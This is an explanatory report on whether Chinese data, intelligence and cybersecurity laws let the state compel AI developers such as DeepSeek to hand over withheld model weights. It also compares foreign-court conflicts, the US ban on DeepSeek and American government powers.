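In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possibly restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The October draft is milder because it does not restrict online access. That July, Xi Jinping, China's leader, also called for both open-source development and stronger control of risks. In August, Webster concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government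 had not yet decided how to balance the two.

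## Can the Chinese state obtain a model that its developer withholds?

The Chinese state can probably obtain a model that its developer withholds. Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security, and none of the main access provisions requires a judge's approval. The evidence is mainly the text of these laws. No compelled transfer of model weights is publicly known, though the authorities would probably keep one secret.

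### Two meanings of security

In the strictest sense, a model is secure only if nobody, including the developer's own government, can get it without the developer's consent. Chinese law limits this kind of security, though it may strengthen security in the looser sense of keeping the model from thieves and foreign governments.

| Who wants the weights | What Chinese law does |
|---|---|
| A thief or a foreign intelligence service | Requires the developer to protect the weights |
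| A foreign court or police force | Bars the developer from handing over data stored in China without official approval |
| A Chinese competitor | Protects the weights as a trade secret if the developer has kept them confidential |
| The Chinese police or state security agencies | Requires the developer to cooperate with a lawful request |

The difference matters most if a developer withholds a model because it is dangerous. If DeepSeek refused to publish a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer networks, an intelligence agency might want it for that ability.

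### What the three laws require

Article 35 of the National People's Congress' Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The agencies must follow "strict approval procedures" set out in other state rules, but the article does not identify who gives the approval. The law's definition of data is broad enough to include model weights.

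Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", in the translation by China Justice Observer (2020). Under Article 16, authorised officers can enter restricted places, question people, and consult or take files.

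The intelligence law also covers military intelligence, which Article 35 does not mention. According to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, military intelligence answers only to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical support for lawful national security work and criminal investigations. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) shows that the article sets no approval procedure of its own. The law defines network operators to include anyone who owns or manages a network, so the definition would cover a developer that offered no public service.

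The developer's technical support could matter as much as the weights. Encrypted weights are useless without the key, and a very large model is hard to run well without the developer's software. Officials could use the Data Security Law to ask for the weights and the Cybersecurity Law to ask for engineers to set them up.

| Provision | Who can ask | Procedure | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
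| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Police, state security | Strict approval, by a body the article does not name | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
| National Intelligence Law, Articles 7 and 14 | Police, state security, military intelligence | "According to law", with no separate approval for a request for help | For obstruction, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if it amounts to a crime |
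| Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | Police, state security | None in the article | An order to comply, then 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |

Article 70 of the Cybersecurity Law sets the fine, according to the Japanese translation by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. China Justice Observer says the National Security Law of 2015 also creates a general duty to give "necessary support and assistance" to state security, police and military bodies.

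### Could a company refuse?

A company that refused outright would face a fine of at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) under either data law, far too little to deter a company like DeepSeek. But the authorities would also order it to comply, and they could fine the responsible managers up to 100,000 yuan each. Under the intelligence law, they could detain people who obstructed an operation. The company would also need the government's goodwill to get export licences and, reportedly, for its senior staff to travel abroad.

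The developer might do better by contesting the scope of the request. It could ask for proof of approval, or argue that the agency did not need the weights for its stated purpose. It could also offer to run the model on its own servers and pass on the answers, which would give the agency much of the benefit without creating another copy of the weights. None of the three laws guarantees that officials would accept.

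The intelligence law bars officials from exceeding their powers or leaking trade secrets. Anyone can report an abuse, and the law promises them confidentiality and protection from retaliation. The Cyberspace Administration, which can also inspect companies, may use what it learns in its cybersecurity work only for cybersecurity. These rules would help a developer if an official passed its weights to a competitor, but much less if an intelligence agency wanted to use the weights itself, since the agency could describe that as national security work.

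The intelligence agencies could also try to copy the weights without the company's cooperation, since Article 15 lets them use technical surveillance after strict approval. A developer that wanted to keep a model from the state would have to delete every copy before anyone asked for it.

DeepSeek promised in its December 2026 policy to protect its models from unauthorised access, but a lawful state request would arguably be authorised.

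### Requests from foreign courts and police

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars companies and individuals in China from giving data stored in mainland China to a foreign court or law enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. The fine is between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, it can rise to 5 million yuan and the company can lose its licence. That maximum is ten times the maximum fine for refusing a Chinese request.

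This could matter if Anthropic sued DeepSeek in an American court over distillation. The judge might order DeepSeek to produce unreleased weights or training records to show whether it had trained on Claude's answers. Under Chinese law, DeepSeek could not comply without permission from Beijing. The court could still insist, because the US Supreme Court held in 1987 that such foreign laws do not remove an American court's power to order a party to produce evidence. DeepSeek might then have to choose which country's penalties to face.

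Article 36 might also affect European oversight. The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act, so Chinese officials could treat it as a law enforcement body and require a developer to get approval before giving the office access to a model stored in China. The article does not mention regulators, and no such case seems to have become public.

The restriction covers only data stored in mainland China, so a copy of the weights on a server in Singapore would probably fall outside it, though export controls might still apply. It also doesn't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights instead of requesting them.

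### Broad and narrow readings

American officials and analysts tend to treat these provisions as a general power of access. Congressional investigators who examined DeepSeek in 2025 concluded that China's cybersecurity and intelligence laws compel companies to share data with the state. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that these laws let the government access DeepSeek's user data without the legal process that the rule of law would require.

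Concern about China's security laws predates DeepSeek. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) called the law's obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" within a month of its passage. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that China's security laws give the government wider legal grounds to obtain data held by American companies in China, and may compel those companies' Chinese employees to help Chinese intelligence services.

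Some lawyers and scholars read the provisions more narrowly, based on their wording. Article 7 of the intelligence law appears among its general principles and requires help only "in accordance with the law", which suggests that an agency needs a specific legal basis for each demand. Article 14 lets an agency require only "necessary" support. In 2018, Huawei's lawyers similarly argued to American regulators that Chinese law did not oblige the company to put back doors in its equipment.

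Both sides have argued mostly about user data and telecommunications, and model weights raise a different question. Police investigating a theft from DeepSeek might need a copy of the stolen weights as evidence, and Article 35 would clearly cover that. An agency that wanted the model as a hacking tool would be taking a product rather than collecting information about a threat, which Article 35, read narrowly, might not allow.

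But the narrow reading gives a developer limited protection, because the key terms are vague. Kokas (2021), in *China's 2021 Data Security Law*, points out that the law never defines a national security interest, and considers the vagueness deliberate. The agencies that would request a model are also the first to decide what national security requires, and no Chinese court is known to have limited a demand for an AI model. The broad reading therefore probably better predicts what would happen, even if the narrow one is closer to the text.

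### China's denials and the American ban

In February 2025, as several governments restricted DeepSeek, China's foreign ministry said that the government had never required, and would never require, companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally. The statement is compatible with the access provisions, because a demand that complied with Article 35 would be legal in China.

The dispute resumed in October 2026, when the US Department of Homeland Security made public an order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The news came a couple of days after DeepSeek released its latest model (Chen, *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, 2026), but the timing was probably a coincidence, since the order is dated 24 July (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI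 From Their Systems*, 2026). The order is based on a 2018 law about supply-chain security in federal purchasing. Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not apply to national security systems.

The order also covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek's technology. These may include software built on downloaded weights, which an agency could run without sending any data to China. Fear of Chinese data requests would not by itself explain a ban on such software.

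China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the restrictions discriminatory and urged Washington to withdraw them. A spokesperson said that China had laws protecting cybersecurity and data privacy, and that its AI companies obeyed the law wherever they operated. The reported statement did not mention the companies' duty to cooperate with China's police and intelligence agencies. A company that obeys American law in the United States can still have to comply with a lawful demand from those agencies in Hangzhou.

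### Influence without a legal order

The state may not need to invoke these laws if it can persuade a company informally. DeepSeek was private in 2025, when Liang Wenfeng controlled it through a partnership that formally owned 99 per cent of the company, but its 2026 fundraising reportedly involved state-linked investors.

A minority shareholder normally has no right to demand technical files, but an investor can negotiate a board seat or a veto. In 2021, a state-linked fund took a 1 per cent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, with the right to appoint a director. It is unclear whether any state-linked investor has comparable rights at DeepSeek. A director would not automatically get a copy of the weights but might learn that a withheld model existed.

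Other evidence shows that officials pay attention to DeepSeek, but not that they control it. Liang attended meetings with China's premier and with Xi Jinping in early 2025, and officials in Zhejiang reportedly screened potential investors. CSIS notes that DeepSeek's login page contained code linked to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company. The code could affect the privacy of people who log in, but it has no evident connection to the machines that store weights.

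The Cyberspace Administration's reported visits to DeepSeek's and Moonshot's offices in September 2026 are more relevant, because they suggest that the authorities can get inside these companies quickly. Nobody has reported that the officials asked for model weights.

### Has a developer ever had to hand over weights?

There is no publicly known case of the Chinese state obtaining a model that a Chinese developer had withheld. That is weak evidence that none has occurred, because China's intelligence law requires anyone who helps with intelligence work to keep it secret, and leaking state secrets about it can lead to detention or prosecution.

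The state has also had little reason to compel developers to hand over models. DeepSeek has published the weights of its best-known models, so the police and the armed forces could download them like anyone else. For other models, they could use the hosted service. According to Anthropic, a user probably connected to the Chinese military did this with Kimi. A withheld model would be the first that agencies could get only from its developer.

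Even then, intelligence agencies might prefer a contract to an order. The intelligence law lets them commission work from companies, reward people who make major contributions and compensate those who lose property by helping. A willing developer could also keep improving the model for the agency, which would be more useful than a single copy handed over reluctantly.

### What the American government could demand

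The US government also has ways to pursue a withheld model. Investigators can seek a warrant or subpoena for files relevant to a crime. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to prioritise government orders for national defence, though it is unsettled whether this could force a developer to supply a model it does not sell. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the act to require developers to report on powerful models, including how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

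An American company has a much better chance of refusing a government demand. A judge normally has to approve a search warrant, and the company can challenge demands in an independent court. In 2016 Apple publicly resisted a court order to help the FBI unlock an iPhone, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. No Chinese AI developer is known to have fought a state security request in public. But the American system is also partly secret, because a special court considers foreign intelligence surveillance in closed hearings and companies are forbidden to disclose some kinds of demand.

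In either country, a government copy of the model would give thieves a second target. Hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency appeared online in 2017, and within weeks attackers used one of them to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England.
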